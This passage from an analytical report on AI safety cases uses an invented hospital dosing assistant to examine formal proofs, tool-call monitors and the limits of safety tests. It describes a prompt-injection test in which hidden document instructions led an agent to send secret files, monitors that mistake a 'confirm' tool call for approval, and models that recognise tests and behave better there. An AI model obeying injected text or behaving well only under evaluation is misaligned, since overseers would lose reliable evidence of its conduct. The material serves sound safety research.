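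A grammar can also restrict which values the model can write. Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, by ruling out impossible answers, such as a three-letter answer to a question whose answer must have four letters. A maximum of 10 milligrams in the morphine field would rule out a dose of 50, which some patients who have taken morphine for a long time need. The model could not write the correct dose for them, so it would write a smaller one, and nobody would notice the error. It would be safer to stop the order and ask a pharmacist.

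### Rules on what an agent may do

An agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example to make a payment or send an email. Each such action is a call to a tool, and a separate program, called a monitor, can check the call before the tool runs. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that takes its rules in a logical language. In ordinary notation, a rule against payments above $500 without approval would be

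Payment(a) ∧ Amount(a) > 500 ∧ ¬Approved(a) ⇒ Deny(a),

where a is the action that the agent wants to take. Unlike a JSON schema, such a rule can use facts from other records. The hospital could therefore require a pharmacist's approval for any morphine order above a limit based on the patient's weight and kidney function.

The monitor guarantees that no forbidden action takes place if every action passes through it and the facts it receives are correct. The guarantee doesn't depend on why the agent attempted an action, so it holds even if someone has tricked the model. Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent with a document containing hidden instructions to send secret files to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the files in all five trials, and with the monitor it sent them in none. On AgentDojo, a standard collection of such attacks, the monitor cut the attack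 success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%, because the rules blocked some legitimate actions.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, got a similar result with an airline's customer-service rules. In their simulations, 234 of the 353 changes that an unmonitored agent made to bookings and other records broke the rules (66.3%). With a monitor, 3 of 116 did (2.6%). The monitored agent made fewer changes but completed its tasks more consistently.

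These rules relate much more directly to harm than a format check does, because people write them with a particular harm in mind. They still allow any harm that an agent can cause through permitted actions. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues' monitor blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before, which the rules allowed. Several small payments can also add up to a large loss, a payment below the limit can go to the wrong person, and an agent can give harmful advice without using any tool.

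A check that an action was "approved" can also test for something other than approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts an action as approved if the agent has already called a tool whose name contains a word such as "confirm", "verify" or "acknowledge". A monitor can easily detect such a call, but the call doesn't show that a person with the authority to approve the action understood it and agreed.

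A language model can make mistakes when it translates written rules into formal ones, so these rules can be wrong like any other specification. In Yu and colleagues' study, the instruction to authenticate a customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules for faults of this kind. In another test, one attack succeeded because a formal rule worked but was weaker than the original.

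### From "cannot" to a score

Some claims about the most capable models concern what they are unable to do, for example that a model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. No verifier can prove this, so developers usually rely on tests, and the claim changes along the way:

- The model cannot do X.
- The model did not do X when our testers tried to make it.
- The model scored below 20% on test T, with certain prompts, tools and numbers of attempts.

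Only the statement about the score follows directly from the results. To conclude that the model cannot do X, the developer has to argue that the tasks in T resemble X, that a score below 20% is too low for real harm, and that nobody outside the company will get more out of the model than the testers did. The last of these linking claims is especially hard to support because a score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, and someone may later find a better prompt or give the model better tools.

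Even if a model fails all 100 tasks in a test, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 3% success rate, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Readers can make this calculation only if they know how many tasks the test had. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra omits this number for an internal test of false statements. In its overview of the model, OpenAI calls it "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", based on comparisons with an earlier model. Such comparisons can support a claim of improvement without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer technical document, is more cautious. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added to its alignment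 section that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### What the tests measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well tests of language models support the conclusions people draw from them. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with a scoring method. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper.

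About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. In 12% of cases, all the tasks came from data that was easy to obtain. This is the nearest equivalent to choosing a property because a tool can prove it. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8% of them concerned alignment, so it doesn't show how common these faults are in safety tests. The experts' answers also involved judgement, and two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately well.

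In an earlier study, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests measure anything other than general ability. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation between 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

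| Safety test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

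Where the correlation is high, a company can train a larger model and present the better score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The choice of test can also reverse the result. More able models tended to look better on the part of BBQ in which the text contains the answer (a correlation of 76.8%) and worse on the ambiguous questions.

A test can be useful in a safety case even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. Scores on a test of whether a model copies doses correctly would probably show this correlation, and the test would still matter to the hospital. Ren and colleagues were asking whether safety research deserves the credit for an improvement, while a hospital needs to know whether the score predicts wrong doses.

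The models in that study are now old, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found related problems with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, matched scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias measure companies report for a new commercial model. A claim that one model is less biased than another may therefore depend on which test the developer chose.

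### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. According to Fortune (2025), the company still considered the model safe but called the result an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic.

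Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of real conversations. If it recognises a share a of the test conversations and behaves perfectly in those, the test will show a rate of

m(1 − a).

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, a twentieth of the rate when it doesn't recognise a test.

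Nobody can directly measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it can recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast describes a 2026 assessment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might just mention them less often.

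OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on the model reasoning about how it will be graded. OpenAI also cites evidence of test awareness as a reason for caution when its tests find no failures. According to Upstox, Anthropic found a "moderate effect" when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, with the model generally following safety expectations more closely. The size of the effect may differ in other models, but it is a reason to doubt that good behaviour in a test will carry over to real use.

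### Claims that shrink to what the assessor can check

The problem gets worse when the system is more capable than its assessors. Suppose the hospital's assistant also recommends drug combinations for rare diseases, and its recommendations are usually better than the pharmacists' own. When it suggests an unusual combination, the pharmacists cannot tell whether it has found a better treatment or made a dangerous mistake. They can check that each dose is within the published range and that the cited studies exist. If they claim only what they can confirm, they can report those two facts, but not that the recommendations are safe.

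A weak assessor can check a much stronger system if someone has stated exactly what to prove, as with AI-written proofs about software. But for most advice an AI gives a doctor, there is no exact statement of what to prove.

Developers' published risk reports address the possibility that a model could mislead its assessors. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concerns the risk that the model deliberately undermines the people it works for. Two of its main claims are that the company's assessment found no dangerous, consistent goals in the model, and that the model is unable to undermine that assessment, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks. In a pilot report on an earlier model, Anthropic (2025) similarly cited that model's limited ability to reason subtly about tests. This evidence stops applying as models improve, and if a model could deceive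 its assessors, their other findings would also be less trustworthy.

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports start from hazards, as safety engineers recommend. According to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the pilot report examined nine ways in which sabotage could cause serious harm and estimated how much each safeguard would help. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the 2026 report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but suggested more analysis in places. The newsletter Savvymonk reports that METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's main concern was that the model might recognise tests, and it noted some misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

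There is a good case that narrowing a claim is honest. "The model failed all 100 tasks" is true, other people can check it, and it shows readers how much remains unknown. A broad claim that nobody can check gives them less to rely on, however reassuring it sounds. Narrow claims can also act as a warning. If the pharmacists could confirm the safety of 90% of recommendations last year but only 60% this year, the hospital knows it is losing the ability to supervise the assistant.

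Narrowing a safety claim to work that assessors can follow can leave out the most important part of the argument. A system more capable than its assessors is especially likely to cause unexpected harm in the work they cannot follow, which the narrow claim excludes. The safety case might then contain only true statements and still give no reason to believe that patients are safe. A developer under pressure to release a model could also find narrowing convenient, because it lets them leave the hardest questions out of the document instead of answering them.

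Narrowing a claim is reasonable if the permitted use becomes narrower too. If the pharmacists can judge recommendations only for common diseases, the hospital can limit the assistant to those, and the smaller claim then covers everything the assistant does. If the hospital keeps using it for rare diseases, the safety case no longer covers the risk to those patients. Developers of general-purpose models find it harder to limit use because they sell one model for thousands of tasks. They can still withhold particular tools or require human approval for actions whose consequences nobody can assess.

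## Whether a proof misleads its readers and diverts effort

A safety case that contains only true statements can still make a system more dangerous, depending on how people respond to it. Critics who call proofs of easily checked properties "security theater" assume this can happen in two ways. Engineers may spend time on proofs instead of hazards, and readers may believe a proof covers more than it does and stop worrying. Defenders answer that competent readers can see how little a proof that output is valid JSON shows about safety, and discount it.

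That answer deals only with the readers. Suppose the supplier's engineers spend three months proving the format property and never look into misspelled drug names. A hospital manager who gives the proof the right weight still receives an assistant that nobody has tested on misspellings. A clear note about the proof's limits might correct a reader's mistake, but it wouldn't recover the engineers' time.

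### A bonus for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a standard economic model of diverted effort, in which an employer wants a worker to do two things but can measure only one of them. Its example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

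In the model, people do some work without a bonus because they don't mind it. A bonus for the measured task makes them do more of it. If the other task competes for the same time and attention, each extra hour on the measured task makes an hour on the other more of a burden, so people do less of the other task.

Suppose an engineer at the hospital's supplier spends 10 hours a week proving properties and 10 hours looking for causes of wrong doses. Each hour of proving gives patients 1 unit of safety and each hour of looking for causes gives them 3, so the weekly total is 40. The supplier then introduces a bonus for proofs.

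| Situation | Hours on proofs | Hours on hazards | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Bonus, tasks compete | 14 | 8 | 38 |
| Double bonus, tasks compete | 18 | 6 | 36 |
| Bonus, tasks help each other | 14 | 12 | 50 |

With the bonus, the engineer works two hours longer and spends 40% more time on proofs, but the patients are worse off if the tasks compete. The hours in the table follow from a simple assumption about what the work costs the engineer:

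cost = ½a² + ½b² + kab.

Here a is the weekly hours spent on proofs minus 10, b is the weekly hours spent on hazards minus 10, and k is 0.5 if the tasks compete and −0.5 if they help each other. The engineer chooses the hours that maximise the bonus minus this cost. The bonus is 3a, or 6a when doubled.

In general, a small bonus for the measured task lowers the total value if

B₁ < B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂,

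where B₁ is the value of one more hour on proofs, B₂ is the value of one more hour on hazards, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the time the engineer takes from hazards for each extra hour on proofs. In the example, the engineer takes half an hour, and 1 is less than 3 × 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that under this condition the employer may do best to offer no reward for a useful task, even with a perfectly accurate way to measure it.

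Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result about home remodelling. The completion date is easy to measure, but attention to detail is not. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder does not mind how the hours are divided, any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all effort into speed. A fixed price is then best. They offer this as a reason why remodelling contracts rarely reward punctuality, although delays are common.

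### When rewarding proofs does no harm

The result reverses if work on one task makes the other easier, as the last row of the table shows. To specify the unit field, for example, an engineer has to find out which units the pharmacy's software accepts, and may discover that it misreads one of them. In Anthropic's project on open-source libraries, attempts at proof exposed hundreds of bugs, which is evidence that proving can also be a way to find faults.

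A bonus can also be harmless when the tasks compete only a little for time. With the values in the example, it lowers the total only if each extra hour on proofs displaces more than 20 minutes of work on hazards. AI models that write proofs should reduce this displacement, because an engineer can get many more proofs from an hour of work. Someone still has to decide what to prove, and that may require the people who understand the hazards.

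An employer can also give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put the most easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. The supplier could pay its proof engineers a bonus and its hazard analysts a fixed salary. The bonus then wouldn't draw the analysts' time away from hazard analysis, but a supplier whose customers ask only for proofs would still have a reason to hire fewer analysts.

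The model applies only where somebody rewards proofs. The verification competition awards points for them without considering hazards. But few companies use certified classifiers, so few engineers can gain much from certificates at work. As evidence for the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on how electronics firms sell their products. The difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. This fits the theory, but selling electronics is very different from safety engineering. Nobody appears to have measured how much work on hazards a proof displaces.

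### Treating the measure as the goal

Over-reading a proof resembles a mistake studied in management accounting, which Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call surrogation. Managers who make this mistake act as though a measure were the thing it stands for. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers may track a survey score, and its managers may begin to make decisions as if the score were satisfaction. In the paper's two experiments, this tendency was strongest when people's pay depended on a single measure of a goal, and weaker when it depended on several measures of the same goal.

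*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) tested the effect of pay again, with 80 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants read a short business case about a company that valued either stability and accountability or invention, and made decisions as its manager. Some received fixed pay, and others earned more for better performance.

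Performance pay significantly increased surrogation, while the type of company made no detectable difference. The second finding is weak because the study was small. With about 40 people on each side of a comparison, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

Other experiments looked for ways to reduce surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found less of it among managers who had helped select the strategy that the measures represented. Akinyele's summary of that work adds that merely discussing the strategy may not be enough. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that flexibility in the measurement system also reduced surrogation. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation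 of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, suggests a possible explanation for surrogation. Phrases describing measures produced brain activity more like that for concrete words than phrases describing strategy did.

These results apply most directly to the supplier's own managers. A product manager who earns a bonus when the format proof succeeds is in much the same position as the participants with performance pay, and may come to treat "valid JSON" as meaning "safe". The supplier could reduce this risk by tying the bonus to several measures, such as the proof, the rate of wrong doses in trials and pharmacists' ratings.

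They apply less well to an assessor who reads the finished safety case. Pay drove the effect, and an assessor's pay does not normally depend on whether the proof succeeded. Assessors also have training and more time than someone completing an online task. But participants in Akinyele's study could earn at most $9, and a supplier's managers may have far more at stake.

### Results that were never in doubt

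People can also become too confident when no bonus is involved. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that reassure people even when the reassurance is unwarranted. They call this probative blindness ("probative" means serving as proof) and identify historical cases and signs of it in daily safety work.

This can happen when the activity could have had only one result. The hospital's format check comes close to this. When the software blocks every token that would break the format, everyone knows in advance that the orders will be correctly formatted, so a successful check gives them no reason to change their minds about wrong doses.

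As in the earlier example of a check that 95% of assistants pass, an expected result can justify only a small rise in confidence. Suppose a manager is 50% confident that the assistant is safe and becomes 80% confident on hearing about the proof. Even if a failure would have reduced the manager's confidence to zero, this rise is justified only if the manager had thought a failure at least 37.5% likely.

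Accident investigators have described similar faults in safety audits. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 reports on major accidents for statements about what safety audits could have done differently. Investigators criticised some audits for concentrating on paperwork instead of operations and critical hazards. Other audits praised the organisation's performance but missed a threat.

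This is evidence that safety work sometimes diverts effort and gives false reassurance, but it doesn't show how often. Investigators know which hazard caused the accident, so an audit that focused on anything else will look misguided to them. The study had no comparison group of companies that avoided accidents, and their audits may have contained just as much paperwork. Audits also cover far more than proofs do.

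Sometimes a document has a purpose other than informing anyone. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) argue in a theoretical paper, *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, that written safety documents can help an organisation get past an obstacle, such as a contractual requirement, so that work can begin. If the hospital's contract called for "formal verification" without naming a hazard, the format proof would satisfy it. The hospital's managers might never form a false belief about wrong doses, because they might never read the proof.

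### The microprocessor sold as proven

In the 1980s, British government scientists at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical instruments. Its promoters presented it as the first commercially available microprocessor whose design had been proven correct. The claim led to a long dispute about what "proven" meant.

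VIPER's designers described it at several levels of detail, from the effect of each instruction down to individual logic gates. A complete proof would have shown that each level correctly implements the one above. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* (Cohn, 1988) presented a machine-assisted proof for only the first level, as its subtitle states. Later work on the upper levels still had gaps concerning computer arithmetic.

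The designers first checked the lowest levels with a method that depended heavily on people being careful. In August 1989, they repeated the work on a newer version of the chip with an automatic tool. The tool confirmed most of the design but could not check the circuits that detect errors on the chip's connections, which had too many inputs. Nobody completed the formal proof from top to bottom.

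In 1991, Charter Technologies, a company that had sold VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence for misrepresentation. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

Defenders of the claim used "proof" broadly, as most mathematicians do, to mean an argument rigorous enough to convince experts. Specialists in formal verification expected a complete chain of logical steps that a machine could check. A customer might have understood "proof" to mean that the chip would not fail. Neither kind of proof could establish that, since both concern a mathematical model of the circuit and a physical chip can have manufacturing defects.

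The VIPER case shows that even technical people can disagree about how much the word covers, which counts against the defenders' assumption that readers will know how to discount it. It is weaker evidence that customers believed too much, because a company suing over its losses has an interest in saying the claim misled it. The case also differs from the hospital's because VIPER's promoters claimed a proof that was incomplete, whereas the proof about JSON can be complete and still have little to do with wrong doses. A customer who asked to see the whole proof could have discovered the first problem, but not the second.

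### Reviewers who discount

Some reviewers weigh the evidence behind a safety claim, as defenders expect. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its models cannot scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how two of the outside reviewers weighed the evidence, which came largely from tests of the models' behaviour.

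One set of tests concerned situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is an AI under evaluation. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviours tested. They found only weak support for the broader claim that the models lack the basic awareness that would matter in real use. They reached a similar verdict on a claim about the models' ability to act without detection.

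These reviewers distinguished the narrow claim from the broad one, but their conditions made this easier. Their task was to find weaknesses, and their method made them ask how strongly each result supported each claim. They recommended the exercise only if time permits, because it had improved their understanding but its output was not directly useful. The evidence also consisted of test results, which a reader may find easier to doubt than a theorem.

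Ordinary practice is probably less strict. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) asked people who work with these cases about their experience. Its categories for their answers include "gut feel", ratings from 0 to 10, and the complaint that methods for assessing confidence are too immature to rely on. An assessor who relies on gut feeling may well give a proof too much weight, though the study did not test this.

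The formality of a proof may itself reassure readers. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a paper on expert estimates of risk, notes that using experts, combining several opinions and following a set technique all increase confidence in a safety analysis, and questions whether the increase is justified. A proof is more formal than any of these, so it might increase confidence more. But it also gives much stronger grounds for confidence in the statement it proves, and the only mistake is extending that confidence to the hazard.

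Ladkin (2014) questioned how far research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, applies to system safety. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin was responding to people who had cited the bias as a reason to distrust safety cases. Ladkin was not sure how much of the research applied but was convinced that it was much less than they had suggested. This is one specialist's opinion, and Ladkin jokingly allowed that the conviction might itself be a bias.

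No published experiment appears to have tested how safety case reviewers respond to a formal proof. This may be partly because researchers seldom ask whether safety cases work at all. Rae, a co-host of the podcast The Safety of Work, looked through papers and doctoral theses on the subject and found that researchers tend to take the existence of safety cases as given and study how to write or automate them better.

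The critics' claim about readers therefore depends on indirect evidence. The surrogation experiments found an effect, but in people whose pay depended on the measure. The accident reports and VIPER involve professionals, but people noticed these cases because something had gone wrong. Together, this evidence makes over-reading plausible enough to test, particularly among managers with no training in verification. It isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect or to justify the claim that a narrow proof is usually worse than none.

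### An experiment with and without the proof

Researchers could test over-reading by giving assessors a safety case for the hospital's assistant with one serious fault hidden in it. For example, an appendix of trial results might show that the assistant sometimes misreads "mcg", an abbreviation for micrograms, as milligrams. The researchers would randomly assign each assessor to one of four versions, identical except for the evidence about format:

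- no evidence about format;
- a report that 10,000 test orders were all valid JSON;
- a formal proof that every order is valid JSON;
- the same proof, with a plain statement that it does not show that any dose is correct.

Each assessor would estimate the yearly risk of a tenfold overdose, decide whether to approve the assistant, and list any faults. In the earlier calculation, the format check reduced this risk by 2%, from 0.001 to 0.00098. If the proof halved the assessors' average estimate, they would be reading far too much into it. If the 10,000 tests had the same effect, the problem would come from reassuring evidence in general rather than proofs in particular. The fourth version would show whether a plain warning is enough to correct the mistake.

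Finding enough assessors would be difficult. If 40% found the hidden fault without the proof and 25% found it with the proof, the researchers would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if each assessor reviewed several products, some with a proof and some without. They should also run the experiment with hospital managers, who often make the final decision and may respond differently from trained assessors.

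Diverted effort needs a separate experiment, because it happens before anyone reads the safety case. Researchers could give several dozen engineering teams the same assistant, with hazards known only to the researchers, and two weeks to make it safer. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would also have to prove that the assistant's output is valid JSON. If those teams found fewer hazards than the others, the proof would have displaced more useful work, and the researchers could compare that loss with the harm that the proof prevents. They could then repeat the experiment with an AI model writing the proofs, to see whether the loss disappears. If the teams that wrote proofs found more hazards, the proof would have helped their other safety work, and a buyer would have good reason to ask for it even though valid JSON prevents few overdoses.

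## How a reviewer can detect properties chosen for convenience

Hospitals have to approve or reject products before anyone runs such experiments, but a reviewer can still look for signs that a developer proved a property mainly because a tool could check it. A reviewer can apply the seven tests below without following the proof. The set is original to this report, and nobody has measured how well the tests work together.

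### An independent hazard list

A reviewer can ask people who have not seen the developer's properties to list hazards, then mark each hazard that at least one property addresses. The unmarked hazards need other evidence, such as trials. In *TIGARS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) advise engineers to start from the service people receive, not from a component. In a hospital, that service is giving patients the right drug, so the list should also cover the pharmacy's software and the nurses.

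A hazard list is a bad sign if every hazard has a matching property, especially if the hazards just negate the properties, such as "an order is not valid JSON". A developer may also have no list. Google DeepMind published no hazard analysis with its safety case on scheming, so the outside team in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* worked out for itself how severe harm could occur. It concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause such harm without any scheming. The team recommends that reviewers work alone before they compare notes, so that they don't copy the developer or each other.

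The test fails if nobody thinks of an important hazard. A mark can also mislead, because it shows only that a property is related to a hazard. The format check would get a mark beside "wrong dose" even if it prevented only one wrong dose in fifty.

### A harmful system that passes

The reviewer can describe a system that has the property and still causes the hazard, like the classifier that labels every image "cat". A developer who replies that no competent company would build such a system is admitting that something other than the property keeps the real system safe. The safety case should then contain evidence of that other thing.

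Few properties rule out a hazard completely, so a reviewer can nearly always invent a harmful system that passes. Such a counterexample means more if it is ordinary or has already happened. In its safety case, DeepMind assumed that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The outside team answered with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which involved no stealth but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The team's other example, a faulty program that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss was below the team's own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

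### The case without the proof

A reviewer can estimate how likely the hazard is from the safety case without the proof, then read the proof and estimate again. If the estimate stays the same, the proof adds nothing to the top claim. If it falls a lot, the reviewer should be able to name the cause of harm that the proof rules out. "It is mathematically certain" is a bad answer because it describes the proof, not the hazard. If Bloomfield and colleagues are right about local robustness, a vehicle's safety case should be just as strong without a proof of it.

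This test can make useful evidence look useless. If a proof and a large trial both show that orders always include a unit, removing either changes little, but removing both would bring back the doubt. The reviewer should also try removing all the evidence on the same point at once.

### The history of the property

Dated documents can show when the developer identified the hazard, wrote the property and chose the tool. It is a warning sign if the property appears in the developer's notes on the tool months before the first hazard analysis. The reviewer should also ask where each number came from. For a classifier that reads camera images, measurements of the camera's noise would be a good source for the tolerance ε, while choosing a value because a competition used it would be another warning sign.

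A suspicious history is only a reason to examine a property more closely. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues) includes the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin. A reviewer who rejected a property because the tool came first would be making that mistake. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries began with whatever tests already existed, and they still exposed real bugs. A history that looks sound can also mislead, because developers can write the hazard analysis afterwards and backdate it.

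### The theorem beside the claim

The reviewer places the exact statement that the tool checked next to the claim it supports and underlines every difference. A claim about a classifier can widen in steps:

1. Every image within ε of this one gets the same label.
2. The classifier is robust at this image.
3. The classifier is robust.
4. The classifier is secure.

The word "robust" doesn't specify the tolerance or the way of measuring distance. Leaving out "at this image" extends the claim to images that nobody checked, and "secure" extends it to attackers who use entirely different methods. Even a single phrase can overstate what was checked, such as "nearest adversarial example", which Cullen and colleagues objected to in descriptions of certificates.

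A claim can match the theorem exactly and still be irrelevant to the hazard. The format claim, for example, does not rule out most wrong doses. Many reviewers also cannot read formal languages, so they have to compare the claim with a translation of the theorem, and the translation may contain mistakes.

### Dropped properties

A reviewer can ask the developer for a list of the properties it considered or tried to prove but abandoned, with the reason for each. Having no such list after months of work is a bad sign. So is dropping every property close to the hazard because the tool timed out, without providing other evidence in their place.

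Greenwell and colleagues found a similar omission in the safety case for a radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. A panel of experts had decided which uncertain scenarios to analyse. The safety case described how the panel worked but did not mention the scenarios the panel had rejected, so a reader could not tell whether those rejections were right.

A failed proof can be a good sign. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, count it in favour of a formal model that engineers could not prove the property in earlier versions, presumably because this shows the proof could fail. But the engineers may also have adjusted the model until the proof succeeded, so the reviewer needs to know what they changed. The test also depends on developers recording their attempts honestly, and it can make a developer who tried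 ten difficult properties look worse than one who tried only the easiest.

### Past incidents

The reviewer collects past incidents of the hazard and counts how many would not have happened if the property had held. The incidents should come from someone other than the developer. A few selected incidents that all involve the fault the property rules out are poor evidence for the property.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If the property would have prevented none of 20 incidents, it could still prevent up to 14% of such incidents in the long run, at 95% confidence. Incidents from older systems may also have different causes, such as illegible handwriting rather than invalid JSON. The count leaves out any new harm that the property causes, such as wrong doses from invented units. A new kind of system may have no incidents to count.

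### Reviewing the hospital's assistant

The table applies the seven tests to the hospital's claim that wrong doses are rare because every order is valid JSON with all fields filled. Both the hospital and the findings are invented.

| Test | What the reviewers find |
|---|---|
| An independent hazard list | Nurses and pharmacists list 12 ways in which an order can lead to a wrong dose. The property addresses two of them, a missing unit and a missing dose. |
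| A harmful system that passes | An assistant that reads "mcg" (micrograms) as milligrams passes every format check. |
| The case without the proof | Two of three reviewers do not change their estimate of the risk. The third does, but can name no cause of wrong doses that the proof rules out except missing fields. |
| The history of the property | The property first appears in the setup notes for the decoding software, three months before the hazard analysis. |
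| The theorem beside the claim | The theorem covers completed orders that version 2.3 writes from typed requests. The claim covers "every order". The schema also counts a field as filled if it contains an empty piece of text. |
| Dropped properties | The supplier tried to specify that the dose in the order is the dose the doctor meant, and gave up because of abbreviations and misspellings. |
| Past incidents | Of 40 tenfold overdoses in a national database, two involved a missing unit, and one of those began with a typed order. |

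The history would not be a reason to reject the assistant, but two of the other findings point to improvements. By comparing the theorem with the claim, the reviewer found that an order could reach the pharmacy with the unit left blank. The supplier can fix this by changing the schema to require a unit from an approved list, then repeating the proof.

A narrower form of the dropped property can still be checked. When a request contains exactly one number and one unit, a simple program can check that the same number and unit appear in the order, and send any mismatch to a pharmacist. This would catch an order for 50 milligrams of morphine when the doctor typed 5. It would not help with a request that mentions both a dose and the patient's weight.

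The claim that wrong doses are rare still has no evidence behind it, because nobody has counted the wrong doses in a trial. The supplier should mark it as unsupported. In place of the old claim about format, the supplier can write one that goes no further than the new proof:

> Every completed order that version 2.3 of the assistant writes from a typed request is valid JSON and contains a unit from the approved list. The dose and the unit may still be wrong.

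### Faults in real safety cases

Published safety cases contain many faults of the kind these tests are meant to detect. In a 2006 study, Greenwell and colleagues had two reviewers separately read three real cases. Both reviewers knew some logic but were not experts in the systems the cases covered.

| Safety case | Length reviewed | Faults after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages | 29 |
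| The Opalinus Clay waste store | 22 pages | 2 |
| Air traffic control across the whole of European airspace | 2 pages | 14 |

About two-thirds of the faults in the first case concerned relevance, usually because the evidence did not support the claim above it. For example, the authors claimed direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of the four supporting statements said only that someone had specified parts of the training programme. The authors had answered the easier question of whether the training existed on paper instead of whether it was right, much as the hospital's supplier checked for valid JSON instead of correct doses.

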